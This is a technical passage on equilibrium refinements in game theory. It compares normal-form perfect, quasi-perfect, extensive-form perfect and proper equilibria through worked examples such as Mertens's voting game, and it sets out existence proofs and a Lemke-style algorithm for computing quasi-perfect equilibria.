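In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is normal-form perfect exactly when both strategies are admissible. We have just seen one direction. For the other, take a Nash equilibrium $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ in admissible strategies. For each alternative $\tau_1$, list how much better or worse it does than $\sigma_1$ against each of player 2's plans:

$$d(s_2)=u_1(\tau_1,s_2)-u_1(\sigma_1,s_2).$$

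As $\tau_1$ varies, these lists form a polytope that contains the zero vector. Admissibility of $\sigma_1$ means that every list in the polytope with a positive entry also has a negative one. A separation theorem for polytopes then gives strictly positive weights $w(s_2)$ for which every list has a weighted sum of at most zero. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a completely mixed strategy $\omega_2$ against which $\sigma_1$ is a best reply.

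Since $\sigma_1$ is also a best reply to $\sigma_2$, and player 1's payoff is linear in player 2's strategy, $\sigma_1$ is a best reply to every mixture

$$\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)\sigma_2+\tfrac1k\,\omega_2.$$

These mixtures are completely mixed and converge to $\sigma_2$. The same construction for player 2 completes the proof.

An example is the profile in the game of staying out or entering where player 1 stays out and player 2 would play r. We can let $\omega_1$ give probability one third each to staying out, to "enter, then t" and to "enter, then b". Against $\omega_1$, l and r give player 2 the same payoff, so r remains a best reply however small the weight on $\omega_1$. The profile is therefore normal-form perfect. It isn't quasi-perfect if player 1 chooses between t and b only after entering, because t is the better choice at that point and player 2 must then plan l.

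With three players the proof breaks down. Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose to stay or to stray, with a payoff of 1 for staying and 0 for straying regardless of what anyone else does. Player 1 chooses Safe, which always pays 0, or Risky, which pays as follows:

| Risky | Player 3 stays | Player 3 strays |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 stays** | 0 | −1 |
| **Player 2 strays** | −1 | 5 |

The profile in which player 1 plays Risky and the others stay is a Nash equilibrium. Risky is admissible, because it beats Safe when both of the others stray. But if players 2 and 3 stray independently with probabilities $x$ and $y$, Risky is worth

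$$5xy-x(1-y)-y(1-x)=7xy-x-y,$$

which is negative whenever $x$ and $y$ are positive and below 2/7. With a 1% chance of straying for each player, Risky is worth −0.0193. So Risky is never a best reply to small independent trembles, and the equilibrium is not normal-form perfect.

Risky is a best reply when each opponent plays the completely mixed strategy of straying half the time, and it is then worth 0.75. But mixing these strategies jointly with the equilibrium correlates the opponents' trembles. Suppose that, with probability $1/k$, players 2 and 3 switch together to straying half the time. Risky is then worth $0.75/k$, which is positive, but both opponents stray with probability $1/(4k)$, whereas independent players who each stray with probability $1/(2k)$ would both do so with probability only $1/(4k^2)$. In the language of Hillas and Kohlberg, the set of product distributions is not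 convex. Mixing each opponent's strategy separately would keep the trembles independent, but player 1's payoff would no longer be linear in $1/k$.

With three players, the problem can also arise without correlation. In the betting game, the strategy profile in which player 1 chooses Out and players 2 and 3 would both bet is a Nash equilibrium in admissible strategies. Each bet is a best reply to some small tremble by player 1, but no single tremble supports both, because the two bets require contradictory ratios of M to N. This conflict can't occur with two players, because only one player is uncertain about player 1's choice.

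Normal-form perfection is still related to admissibility in games with three or more players. Mertens proposed a stricter notion of an admissible best reply, whose equilibria are normal-form perfect, and argued that it captures what admissibility should mean when players believe that the others act independently. A player who thinks that the others' mistakes might be correlated has less reason to accept this notion.

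### One simultaneous move each

Suppose each player moves exactly once, without seeing what anyone else does. Each player then has one information set, a complete plan is a single action, and behaviour strategies are the same thing as mixed strategies. There is no later play to optimize, so

$$V_h(a;b_{-n})=u_n(a,b_{-n}).$$

The definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium now requires any action with positive probability to be a best reply to every profile in a sequence of completely mixed profiles, which is exactly the definition of normal-form perfect equilibrium. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* to show that quasi-perfect equilibria need not be proper, since normal-form perfect equilibria need not be.

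We can turn van Damme's example into such a game by having R choose from (T,a), (T,b) and B in a single move while C chooses c or d. The profile (B;c) still fails, this time because B is weakly dominated. More generally, any normal-form perfect equilibrium of a table is quasi-perfect in the tree where all players move once and simultaneously, though not necessarily in the tree the table came from.

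### Many profiles, one image

The projection is many-to-one. For example, suppose a single player can choose Out for a payoff of 2, or In. After In, the player chooses g for a payoff of 1 or b for a payoff of 0. The only quasi-perfect strategy is to choose Out and plan g, but "Out, with g planned" and "Out, with b planned" both project to the same row, Out. So we can't tell from a point in the reduced table whether the behaviour that produced it was quasi-perfect, only whether some quasi-perfect equilibrium projects there.

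Going from the tree to the table, there is also a choice to make. The product formula picks one mixed strategy for each behaviour strategy, but others lead to the same endpoints with the same probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Hou and colleagues count the freedom this leaves. Let $|S_n|$ be the number of $n$'s plans, leaving out actions at information sets that a plan excludes, and let $|A(h)|$ be the number of actions at $h$. Once we fix the probabilities of all the sequences, the number of free variables in the mixed strategy is

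$$|S_n|-1-\sum_{h\in H_n}\big(|A(h)|-1\big).$$

For player 1 in the game with In and Exit, this is $5-1-3=1$, the number we called $w$. For the player who answers one of 20 observable moves in one of two ways, it is 1,048,555. Zhang and colleagues work with the compact description and do not record which mixed strategy produced it, because that would require storing exponentially many probabilities.

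For Nash equilibrium, the choice obviously makes no difference, since equivalent strategies give everyone the same payoffs. Normal-form perfection needs a little more care. If we replace $\sigma$ with an equivalent profile $\sigma'$, the old completely mixed sequence still converges to $\sigma$, and we need one that converges to $\sigma'$. To build it, separate the intended strategy from the slips:

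$$\sigma_n^k=(1-\delta_k)\,\sigma_n+\delta_k\,\rho_n^k.$$

Because $\sigma^k_n$ converges to $\sigma_n$, we can choose $\delta_k \to 0$ such that every $\rho_n^k$ is completely mixed. We then replace $\sigma_n$ with $\sigma'_n$ and leave the slips unchanged. The new strategies are completely mixed, converge to $\sigma'_n$, and give everyone the same payoffs as the old ones. So each $\sigma'_n$ is a best reply to every term of the new sequence, and $\sigma'$ is normal-form perfect too.

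Hou and colleagues (2025) use this fact to prove that whether a mixed profile is normal-form perfect depends only on the probabilities it gives to sequences. Their proof assumes that the new sequence exists, and the construction above supplies it.

Deleting duplicate or redundant plans doesn't affect the conclusion either, so it holds for both senses of "reduced normal form". The reduction is a linear map, so it preserves convergence. Every plan that remains keeps at least its original probability, so completely mixed strategies stay completely mixed. Payoffs don't change, and every strategy in the smaller table was already available in the larger one, so best replies remain best replies.

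Govindan and Wilson require that a redundant plan give the same payoffs to every player, not just to the player who uses it. This matters because R might be indifferent between two plans whatever C does, while C's best reply depends on which plan R uses. Deleting one of the plans would then leave R's payoffs unchanged but could change C's best reply.

### Where the assumptions enter

The tree must be finite so that backward induction can start from last information sets and optimal continuations exist. Finiteness also makes each expected payoff a finite sum of products, so the inequalities still hold in the limit. Chance moves must have positive probabilities; otherwise some information sets might be unreachable even with trembles.

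Perfect recall does more of the work. It lets us compute beliefs at an information set without knowing the player's own earlier probabilities, and it puts each endpoint after at most one of the player's first information sets. Continuation payoffs therefore add up without interfering with each other. It also guarantees, through Kuhn's theorem, that a player who can't gain by switching to another behaviour strategy can't gain by switching to a mixed one. (The redefinitions by Hillas and Kvasov are for games where this fails.)

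The proof that the projection is a Nash equilibrium treats one player at a time, so each player could have a separate sequence of trembles, as long as every sequence converged to the equilibrium. Separate sequences would also be enough for admissibility. Only normal-form perfection needs a single sequence for all players, and the example of the two bettors shows that this requirement matters.

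## Ignoring one's own mistakes: the contrast with extensive-form perfect equilibrium

Selten's perfect equilibrium also requires players to choose optimally while the trembles are still present. Yet (B,a;c) is perfect in van Damme's example, even though B is weakly dominated. This can happen because players in Selten's model allow for their own later trembles as well as everyone else's.

### Selten's test

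A behaviour profile $b$ is an extensive-form perfect equilibrium if there is a sequence of completely mixed profiles $b^k$, converging to $b$, such that for every player $n$, every information set $h$ of that player and every action $a$ at $h$,

$$b_n(a\mid h)>0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad W_h(a;b^k)=\max_{a'}W_h(a';b^k)\ \text{ for all } k.$$

Here $W_h(a;b^k)$ is $n$'s expected payoff from $h$ onwards after choosing $a$ if everyone, including $n$, then follows $b^k$. The definition of quasi-perfect equilibrium differs only in using $V_h(a;b^k_{-n})$, the expected payoff if $n$ instead plays as well as possible after $a$. If no player ever moves twice on the same path, $V_h$ and $W_h$ are equal, and so are the two sets of equilibria.

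Selten's test can also be described by giving each information set to a separate agent, who makes only that choice and receives the original player's payoffs. The payoff table for these agents is called the agent normal form. As Etessami notes, a game has exactly the same perfect equilibria as its agent normal form, but not always the same Nash equilibria. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 1 or go on, and after going on can choose x for 2 or y for 0. If two agents make these choices, "stop, with y planned" is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent gains by changing alone. A single player would change both choices and get 2. Trembles remove this equilibrium because the first agent may go on by mistake, so the second agent prefers x.

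Hillas and Kvasov point out that there is no need to distinguish between kinds of perfection in the agent normal form, because each agent has only one information set. The extensive-form perfect equilibria of a game are therefore the quasi-perfect equilibria of the same tree with a different agent at each information set. Under Selten's concept, players allow for their own later mistakes as they do for other players' mistakes.

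### Neither concept contains the other

In van Damme's example, R can play T and keep the decision, or play B and leave it to C. Selten's extensive-form perfection allows either move, depending on which player is less likely to make a mistake. If both are equally likely to make one, R is indifferent. Every mixture of T and B is then part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, whereas quasi-perfection allows only T.

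Govindan and Wilson make the same point in their 2025 paper with a small example from Mertens. In it, player I must play U and then u in a quasi-perfect equilibrium, but an outcome in which player I starts with D is also extensive-form perfect.

The inclusion goes the other way in the one-player game where Out gives a payoff of 1, In followed by G gives 1, and In followed by B gives 0. Quasi-perfection requires the player to plan G but allows any mixture of Out and In, whereas extensive-form perfection allows only Out.

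*Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) shows how two rules for trembles produce this difference. Under Selten's rule, every action must have probability at least $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, a player who goes In with probability 0.9 ends at B with probability at least 0.09, while a player who goes In with probability 0.1 can reduce this to 0.01. The player should therefore go In as rarely as possible. The paper's alternative rule sets minimum probabilities for sequences of actions, $\varepsilon$ for a sequence of one action and $\varepsilon^2$ for a sequence of two. The sequence "In, then B" must then have probability at least 0.01, however often the player goes In. A player who goes In with probability 0.9 can choose B at the second move with probability of only about 0.011. Going In more often doesn't raise the minimum probability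 of ending at B, so both first moves are optimal.

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes the two concepts as incomparable and cites Mertens for this. Mertens showed the stronger result that in some games the two have no equilibrium in common.

### Mertens's voting game

The game comes from Mertens's *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (1995). Two players agree about what a good decision would be but must vote on which of them will make it. Player 1 votes, and then player 2 votes without seeing player 1's vote.

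| Votes | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both vote for player 1 | Player 1 decides |
| Both vote for player 2 | Player 2 decides |
| Each votes for themselves | A fair coin picks who decides |
| Each votes for the other | The right decision follows automatically |

The player selected to decide then chooses right or wrong, without learning whether the other player's vote or the coin selected them. So each player has two information sets, one for voting and one for deciding. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest payoffs of 10 to both players for a right decision. For a wrong decision, they suggest 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other, who feels slightly less bad about it.

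These are player 1's payoffs in the reduced table, and player 2's are the mirror image. "Self" and "other" say whom the player votes for:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2: self, right | Player 2: self, wrong | Player 2: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self, right** | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| **Self, wrong** | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Other** | 10 | 1 | 10 |

"Self, right" weakly dominates both other plans. The same is true for player 2, so the game has only one equilibrium in admissible strategies.

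To find the quasi-perfect equilibria, let $q$ be the probability that player 2 votes for themselves at some point in the sequence, and let $y$ be the probability that player 2 would decide wrongly. Player 1 plans to decide rightly and ignores the chance of failing to do so. Player 1's vote therefore matters only if player 2 votes for themselves. Voting for player 2 then leaves the decision to player 2, at an expected cost of $9y$. Voting for oneself leaves it to the coin, which halves the cost. The advantage of voting for oneself is

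$$4.5\,qy,$$

which is positive throughout the sequence. Player 1 must vote for themselves, and so must player 2 by the same argument. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium, both players vote for themselves and plan to decide rightly.

In Selten's test player 1 also has some probability $x$ of deciding wrongly. If player 2 votes for themselves, leaving the choice to the coin costs player 1 an expected $5x+4.5y$, compared with $9y$ from voting for player 2. If player 2 votes for player 1, voting for oneself costs $10x$ and voting for player 2 costs nothing. The advantage of voting for oneself is now

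$$q(4.5y-5x)-10(1-q)x.$$

This can be zero or more only if $4.5y>5x$, which means that player 2 is more likely than player 1 to decide wrongly. Player 2 can vote for themselves only if $4.5x>5y$. The two conditions can't both hold, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one player votes for the other with certainty, which is weakly dominated. The two sets of equilibria are therefore disjoint.

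(The smaller loss for the player who didn't decide makes no difference to the argument. If a wrong decision gave both players 0, the term in brackets would be $5(y-x)$, and the conditions would still conflict.)

These inequalities give all the extensive-form perfect equilibria. If both players err at the same rate, each votes for the other. If player 2's errors are rare enough, player 2 can instead vote for themselves while player 1 votes for player 2. At some intermediate rate, player 2 is indifferent and may mix. So the extensive-form perfect equilibria are the profiles in which both players plan to decide correctly, at least one votes for the other, and the remaining vote can be anything. Both players get 10 in all of these equilibria and in the quasi-perfect equilibrium, so the two concepts differ only in the votes.

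Selten's test creates the conflict by requiring both players to use the same $x$ and $y$. Voting for oneself makes sense only for the more reliable player, so it can't make sense for both. If each could use a private estimate, both could vote for themselves. Suppose each player expects to err with probability 0.001, and expects the other to err with probability 0.01 and to vote for themselves with probability 0.99. The advantage of voting for oneself is then about 0.04 for both. Quasi-perfection also uses one sequence for everyone, but each player's vote depends only on the other's errors, so they don't have to agree on who is more reliable.

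### Admissibility and backward induction together

Many game theorists had assumed that perfect equilibrium was preferable to sequential equilibrium because it avoided dominated choices. Mertens, in a passage that Blume and Meier quote, gives as one example a 1988 book by John Harsanyi and Selten that cites a paper by Kohlberg and Mertens. He adds that all four should have known better. Perfection rules out dominated strategies when all players move once and simultaneously, but in an extensive-form game it rules them out only for the separate agents. Choices that are sensible for each agent can together form a dominated strategy for the player.

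Mertens argued for quasi-perfection because it secures admissibility without giving up backward induction. Sequential equilibrium requires sensible behaviour at every information set but permits dominated plans. Normal-form perfect equilibrium excludes dominated plans but permits foolish behaviour at information sets that a player's own plan avoids. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium meets both standards. Mertens found it an "irony of terminology" that the "quasi" concept should be "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

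The voting game also affects the choice of axioms for selecting equilibria. Stable sets contain only admissible equilibria, so no stable set of this game contains an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. If Govindan and Wilson had based their backward-induction axiom on Selten's concept, stability would have violated it.

### An objection from the agent normal form

Blume and Meier accept Mertens's criticism of perfect equilibrium but think that quasi-perfection has a similar fault. Their example is the one-player game with Out and In. If separate agents make the two choices, the payoff to each of them is:

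| | Second agent plans G | Second agent plans B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays Out** | 1 | 1 |
| **First agent plays In** | 1 | 0 |

In is weakly dominated in this table, but quasi-perfection allows it. Blume and Meier ask why a player should risk a mistake later when they can have the best possible payoff at once. (Van Damme used the same kind of example in 1984 and did not find the behaviour odd.)

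In the ordinary table the player has three plans, Out, "In, then G" and "In, then B", which pay 1, 1 and 0. Nobody else makes a choice, so neither of the first two plans dominates the other. Out is better in the agent table only because that table includes the possibility that the second agent plans B, which a player who is certain of choosing G has no reason to consider. Out therefore dominates In only if the player's own later choice is uncertain, which quasi-perfection rules out. A defender of Selten can make the reverse argument about van Damme's example, where "T, then a" dominates B only if R can be sure of carrying out the whole plan.

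### Self-doubt on a smaller scale

Blume and Meier let players take their own trembles into account, but only to break ties. Each agent chooses a best reply, assuming that other players' agents tremble with probabilities $\eta$ and the same player's agents tremble with probabilities $\xi$. Setting $\xi=\eta$ and letting both go to zero would give extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier instead hold $\eta$ fixed while $\xi$ goes to zero, then let $\eta$ go to zero. They call the resulting profiles perfect quasi-perfect equilibria.

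In van Damme's example with one tremble of each size, T is worth $1-\xi$ and B is worth $1-\eta$, so R plays T once $\xi$ is smaller than $\eta$. In the one-player game, the only trembles are the player's own, so In is worth $1-\xi$ and the player chooses Out.

The order of the limits matters in the voting game. Suppose each player intends to vote for the other and to decide rightly, and makes the opposite choice with probability $\eta$ in the other's eyes. Then the advantage of voting for oneself is

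$$4.5\eta^2-(10-5\eta)\xi.$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\xi=0.0001$, the advantage of voting for oneself is negative. Each player thinks their own mistakes are a hundred times less likely than the other's, and still votes for the other, because voting for oneself helps only if the other player makes mistakes in both voting and deciding, which has probability $\eta^2$. One's own mistakes must therefore be rarer than combinations of other people's mistakes, not just rarer than any single one. Letting $\xi$ go to zero first ensures this. At $\xi=0.00001$, the advantage is positive.

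| Game | Extensive-form perfect | Quasi-perfect | Perfect quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Van Damme's example** | Any mixture of T and B | T | T |
| **One player, Out or In** | Out | Any mixture of Out and In | Out |
| **Voting game** | At least one votes for the other | Both vote for themselves | Both vote for themselves |

Blume and Meier prove that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium. For fixed $\eta$ and $\xi$, the agents play a finite game, which has a Nash equilibrium. The set of behaviour profiles is compact, so some sequence of these equilibria converges as $\xi$ goes to zero, and some sequence of the resulting limits converges as $\eta$ goes to zero.

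They also prove that all these equilibria are quasi-perfect. Suppose that, in the limit as $\xi$ goes to zero, some player could gain at an information set by following a better continuation. Take the last such information set on a path. The player's later choices are already optimal, so changing only the choice at this information set must raise the payoff. Sufficiently small trembles by the player can't cancel that gain, so the agent there would already have made the change.

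It follows that these equilibria are admissible in the ordinary normal form. They are admissible in the agent normal form too, because every agent's choice is a best reply to some completely mixed behaviour by all the other agents. In 2019 Blume and Meier knew of no other concept with both properties. Their existence proof also shows that every game has at least one quasi-perfect equilibrium that is admissible in the agent normal form, which the earlier examples might have put in doubt.

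But no equilibrium of the voting game is both perfect and quasi-perfect, so no concept that always has an equilibrium can refine both. Blume and Meier's concept favours quasi-perfection in that game by letting the players disagree about the probability that player 1 decides wrongly, which is $\xi$ in player 1's calculation and $\eta$ in player 2's. Blume and Meier suggest that such asymmetries could be useful elsewhere, for example in modelling groups whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders.

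### Slips or doubts about other people?

If trembles are real slips, voting for the other player in Mertens's game can be sensible. A player who knows that they err five times as often as the other should not want the job. The plan that dominates this vote does so only if it is carried out without error, so dominance is not a good reason to reject the vote.

But Selten's test doesn't depend on how often people slip. An equilibrium passes if some sequence of trembles supports it, so in van Damme's example both first moves pass, regardless of whether R or C is more reliable. Harsanyi and Selten avoided this freedom in choosing trembles by concentrating on the case where all errors have the same small probability. In the voting game, this leads each player to vote for the other, but it requires the additional assumption that the players have equal error rates.

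Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that known error rates are better modelled in the game itself. We can add a chance move after a player chooses "right" that changes the decision to "wrong" with probability 0.05 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 2. These probabilities stay fixed while the trembles go to zero. Player 1 now does better by voting for player 2, however player 2 votes. Since player 1 will almost certainly vote for player 2, player 2 does better by voting for player 1 and getting the automatic right decision. In the only quasi-perfect equilibrium of the amended game, each player votes for the other. Quasi-perfection can therefore accommodate players who make mistakes, as long as the modeller specifies the error rates.

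Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that a strong form of rationality requires some noise, with players ascribing irrationality to each other with small probability. Hillas and Kohlberg reject the claim that analysis is impossible without mistakes. Still, Aumann's wording fits quasi-perfection rather well, since it concerns what players think about one another. If trembles represent players' doubts about each other, the players in Mertens's example have no reason to avoid a job they know how to do.

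On this reading, the objection to In is also much weaker. A lone player faces no strategic uncertainty, so they should be indifferent between Out and "In, then G" in the game as written. Blume and Meier's refinement is a reasonable way to break the tie for a player whose self-doubt is too small to quantify. A player who expects to choose B by accident once in a thousand times can include that risk in the game tree. In is then worth 0.999, so quasi-perfection itself requires Out.

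## Existence: proofs, algorithms and limits

Every finite extensive-form game with perfect recall has a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Blume and Meier's refinement gives one proof, since its equilibria always exist and are always quasi-perfect. The original 1984 proof uses the proper equilibria of the game's payoff table.

### Proper equilibria of a table

Take a completely mixed profile $\sigma$ of a payoff table and a number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The profile is $\varepsilon$-proper if, for every player $n$ and all plans $s$ and $s'$ of that player,

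$$u_n(s,\sigma_{-n})<u_n(s',\sigma_{-n})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma_n(s)\le\varepsilon\,\sigma_n(s').$$

A proper equilibrium is a limit of $\varepsilon$-proper profiles as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Normal-form perfection only requires each inferior plan to be rare. Properness also limits their probabilities relative to one another, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the third-best plan can have at most a hundredth of the probability of the second-best.

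Myerson, in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978), proved by a fixed-point argument that every finite table has a proper equilibrium. Let $m$ be the largest number of plans any player has, and require every plan to have probability at least $\delta=\varepsilon^m/m$. For each profile $\sigma$ that meets this requirement, let $F_n(\sigma)$ be the set of player $n$'s permitted strategies $\tau_n$ with $\tau_n(s)\le\varepsilon\,\tau_n(s')$ whenever $s$ does worse than $s'$ against $\sigma_{-n}$. A fixed point is a profile $\sigma$ with $\sigma_n$ in $F_n(\sigma)$ for every $n$, and any such profile is $\varepsilon$-proper.

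Kakutani's fixed-point theorem provides such a $\sigma$ if each $F_n(\sigma)$ is nonempty and convex and the graph of $F$ is closed. $F_n(\sigma)$ is nonempty because we can give each plan a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^r$, where $r$ is the number of plans that do strictly better. Every plan then has probability at least $\varepsilon^{m-1}/m$, which is more than $\delta$. $F_n(\sigma)$ is convex because the conditions on $\tau_n$ are linear inequalities. The graph is closed because a plan that does strictly worse against $\sigma$ also does strictly worse against every nearby profile. By compactness, some sequence of these fixed points converges as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

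*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* describes another method, due to Kohlberg and Mertens. It restricts a player with $m$ plans to weighted averages of the reorderings of $(1,\varepsilon,\dots,\varepsilon^{m-1})$, scaled to sum to 1. These averages form a polytope called a permutahedron. With three plans and $\varepsilon=0.1$, its corners are the six reorderings of roughly (0.901, 0.090, 0.009). If a player gives a worse plan more weight than a better one, swapping the two weights raises the payoff. At an optimal corner, a worse plan therefore has at most $\varepsilon$ times the weight of a better one, and averages of optimal corners satisfy the same inequality. So every Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player is restricted to their permutahedron is $\varepsilon$-proper.

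### Van Damme's theorem

The main theorem of *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* is that every proper equilibrium $\sigma$ of a game tree's normal form is equivalent to some quasi-perfect equilibrium $b$ of the tree.

To prove it, let $\sigma^k$ be $\varepsilon_k$-proper profiles that converge to $\sigma$, with $\varepsilon_k$ going to zero. Each $\sigma^k$ is completely mixed, so Kuhn's formula turns it into a completely mixed behaviour profile $b^k$. Let $b$ be the limit of a convergent subsequence of the $b^k$, and let $M$ be the largest number of plans any player has. We will show that $b^k$ is $M\varepsilon_k$-quasi-perfect.

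We omit the index $k$ for now. Suppose that $a$ is worse than $a'$ at player $n$'s information set $h$, so that $V_h(a;b_{-n})<V_h(a';b_{-n})$. For any plan $s$ that allows $h$ and chooses $a$ there, let the repaired plan $r(s)$ choose $a'$ at $h$, follow a best continuation afterwards, and otherwise agree with $s$.

Under perfect recall, player $n$ can get to the later information sets where the two plans differ only by passing through $h$. The repaired plan therefore still allows $h$, and it leads to the same endpoints as $s$ whenever play misses $h$. If $P(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players let play reach $h$, then

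$$u_n(r(s),\sigma_{-n})-u_n(s,\sigma_{-n})\;\ge\;P(h)\,\big[V_h(a';b_{-n})-V_h(a;b_{-n})\big]\;>\;0.$$

Because $\sigma$ is $\varepsilon$-proper, we have $\sigma_n(s)\le\varepsilon\,\sigma_n(r(s))$. So the plan with the mistake is far less likely than the same plan with the mistake repaired, even if both are very unlikely.

Now add these inequalities over all the plans that allow $h$ and choose $a$. There are at most $M$ of them, and each repaired plan is one of those that allow $h$ and choose $a'$. Dividing by the total probability of the plans that allow $h$ gives

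$$b_n(a\mid h)\le M\varepsilon\, b_n(a'\mid h)\le M\varepsilon.$$

So every non-optimal action has probability at most $M\varepsilon$, and $b$ is quasi-perfect. The profile $b$ is equivalent to $\sigma$ because $b^k$ and $\sigma^k$ are equivalent for every $k$. If the table has merged duplicate plans, we first divide each merged plan's probability equally among its copies. This multiplies $\varepsilon$ by at most $M$, so the proof still works.

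A one-player game illustrates the proof. Out has payoff 2, "In, then g" has payoff 1 and "In, then b" has payoff 0. In the reduced table, we can give these three plans probabilities proportional to 1, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, only Out keeps positive probability, so the limit doesn't determine whether the player plans g or b. But for every $\varepsilon > 0$, g is $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as b after In, so we conclude that the player plans g. Normal-form perfection would also allow probabilities proportional to 1, $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon$, which would lead us to conclude that the player plans b.

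The theorem is false for Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Ganzfried shows this with a one-player game in which Out has payoff 1, "In, then G" has payoff 1 and "In, then B" has payoff 0. The mixed strategy that plays (Out,G), (Out,B), (In,G) and (In,B) with probabilities proportional to $\eta$, $\eta$, 1 and $\eta^2$ is $\eta$-proper. As $\eta$ goes to 0, it converges to "In, then G", which is not extensive-form perfect.

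The sequence $\sigma^k$ in van Damme's proof does not depend on the tree, so, as Hillas points out, the same sequence supports the equilibrium in every tree with the same table. The proof also shows that the equilibrium is quasi-proper, which is a stronger property than quasi-perfection. A quasi-proper equilibrium is a limit of profiles in which the probability of a worse action is at most a small multiple of the probability of any better one.

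### A direct proof with perturbed sequences

In 2007 Miltersen and Sørensen knew of no very simple and direct proof that quasi-perfect equilibria exist. Their own perturbation, which we compared with Selten's rule, comes close to supplying one. It requires every sequence of $d$ actions by one player to have realization weight at least $\varepsilon^d$. They show that every Nash equilibrium of the two-player game with these minimum weights is $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect.

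The argument moves a little weight from one continuation to another. Let $x$ be player $n$'s realization plan in such an equilibrium, and suppose that $n$ chooses $a$ at $h$ with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, some action at each later information set also has probability greater than $\varepsilon$. Let $x'$ be the plan that follows $x$ until $h$, then chooses $a$ and afterwards only these likely actions. Let $x^*$ follow $x$ until $h$ and then use any other continuation. For a small positive $\delta$, consider

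$$\tilde x=x+\delta\,(x^*-x').$$

Only the sequences $x'$ uses from $h$ onwards can lose weight. If $n$ has taken $d$ actions before $h$, the sequence leading to $h$ has weight at least $\varepsilon^d$. Each likely action multiplies the weight by more than $\varepsilon$, so the sequences that lose weight start strictly above their minimum, and $\tilde x$ is permitted when $\delta$ is small enough. Since the payoff is linear in $n$'s plan, moving to $\tilde x$ changes the payoff by $\delta$ times the difference between the payoffs of $x^*$ and $x'$. In equilibrium this difference can't be positive, so $x'$ is at least as good as every alternative and $a$ begins an optimal continuation.

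For small $\varepsilon$, the restricted strategy sets are nonempty, compact and convex, so the standard fixed-point argument gives a Nash equilibrium. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium. Miltersen and Sørensen state the lemma for two players because they want to compute equilibria, but the argument fixes every other player's plan, so it works for any number of players.

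In van Damme's example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, suppose C chooses d with the minimum probability of 0.1. R gives the minimum weights of 0.1 to B and 0.01 to "T, then b", and the remaining 0.89 to "T, then a". R's payoff is then 0.98. Shifting as much weight as possible to B would lower it to 0.90.

Etessami proves existence directly for any number of players, using for each $\varepsilon > 0$ a continuous function on behaviour profiles whose fixed points are all $\varepsilon$-quasi-perfect. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists. By compactness, some sequence of these fixed points converges as $\varepsilon \to 0$, and its limit is a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

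### Following a path to an equilibrium

With two players, the minimum weights also lead to an algorithm. Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' realization plans. For each of player 1's sequences $\sigma$, let $w_\sigma$ be the amount by which its last action falls short of the best action at the same information set, given optimal play afterwards. (The algorithm measures this loss before dividing by the probability that the others let play reach the information set.) Then player 1 is playing a best reply exactly when, for every $\sigma$,

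$$w_\sigma\ge 0,\qquad x_\sigma\ge\varepsilon^{|\sigma|},\qquad w_\sigma\,\big(x_\sigma-\varepsilon^{|\sigma|}\big)=0,$$

where $|\sigma|$ is the number of actions in $\sigma$. Either the last action is optimal or the sequence has its minimum weight. Player 2's conditions have the same form.

The shortfalls are linear in the other player's weights and in auxiliary variables for the values at information sets. The system is therefore a linear complementarity problem: it consists of linear constraints and pairs of non-negative quantities, and at least one quantity in each pair must be zero. Carlton Lemke published an algorithm for such problems in 1965. It adds an artificial variable large enough to satisfy all the inequalities, then moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, swapping one variable at each step. Along the way, at most one pair may have both quantities above zero. If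 the artificial variable reaches zero, the remaining variables solve the original problem.

The path ends at an equilibrium unless it returns to an earlier corner or runs off to infinity. A tiny extra perturbation breaks ties, which prevents a return. For ordinary Nash equilibria, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel had already shown that the path cannot run off to infinity after a large constant is subtracted from all payoffs, and their proof applies unchanged to the problem with minimum weights.

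Miltersen and Sørensen treat $\varepsilon$ as a symbol. Their algorithm compares two polynomials in $\varepsilon$ by the coefficients of the lowest power on which they differ. For example, $3\varepsilon^2$ counts as smaller than $0.001\varepsilon$, which is correct for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/3000. The resulting realization weights are polynomials that describe an equilibrium for all sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The algorithm divides one weight by another to get an action's probability before taking the limit, because the weights themselves may vanish. Since these limits are ratios of coefficients, every two-player game with rational payoffs and chance probabilities has a quasi-perfect equilibrium in rational probabilities.

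In a zero-sum game, the conditions reduce to a linear programme. This case mattered to Miltersen and Sørensen because programmers were using sequence-form methods to find strategies for large poker games. Koller and Pfeffer had noticed that a player following a strategy that guarantees a win of \$1 may still play for that \$1 after the opponent blunders and offers \$10,000. A Nash equilibrium permits this because the blunder has probability zero, but in a quasi-perfect equilibrium the player takes the \$10,000.

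Known polynomial-time methods for linear programming need an actual number in place of the symbol $\varepsilon$. A polynomial with bounded integer coefficients keeps the same sign for all sufficiently small positive $\varepsilon$, so it is enough to choose a number below the bound. For a programme with $N$ equations and coefficients of size at most $V$, Miltersen and Sørensen use

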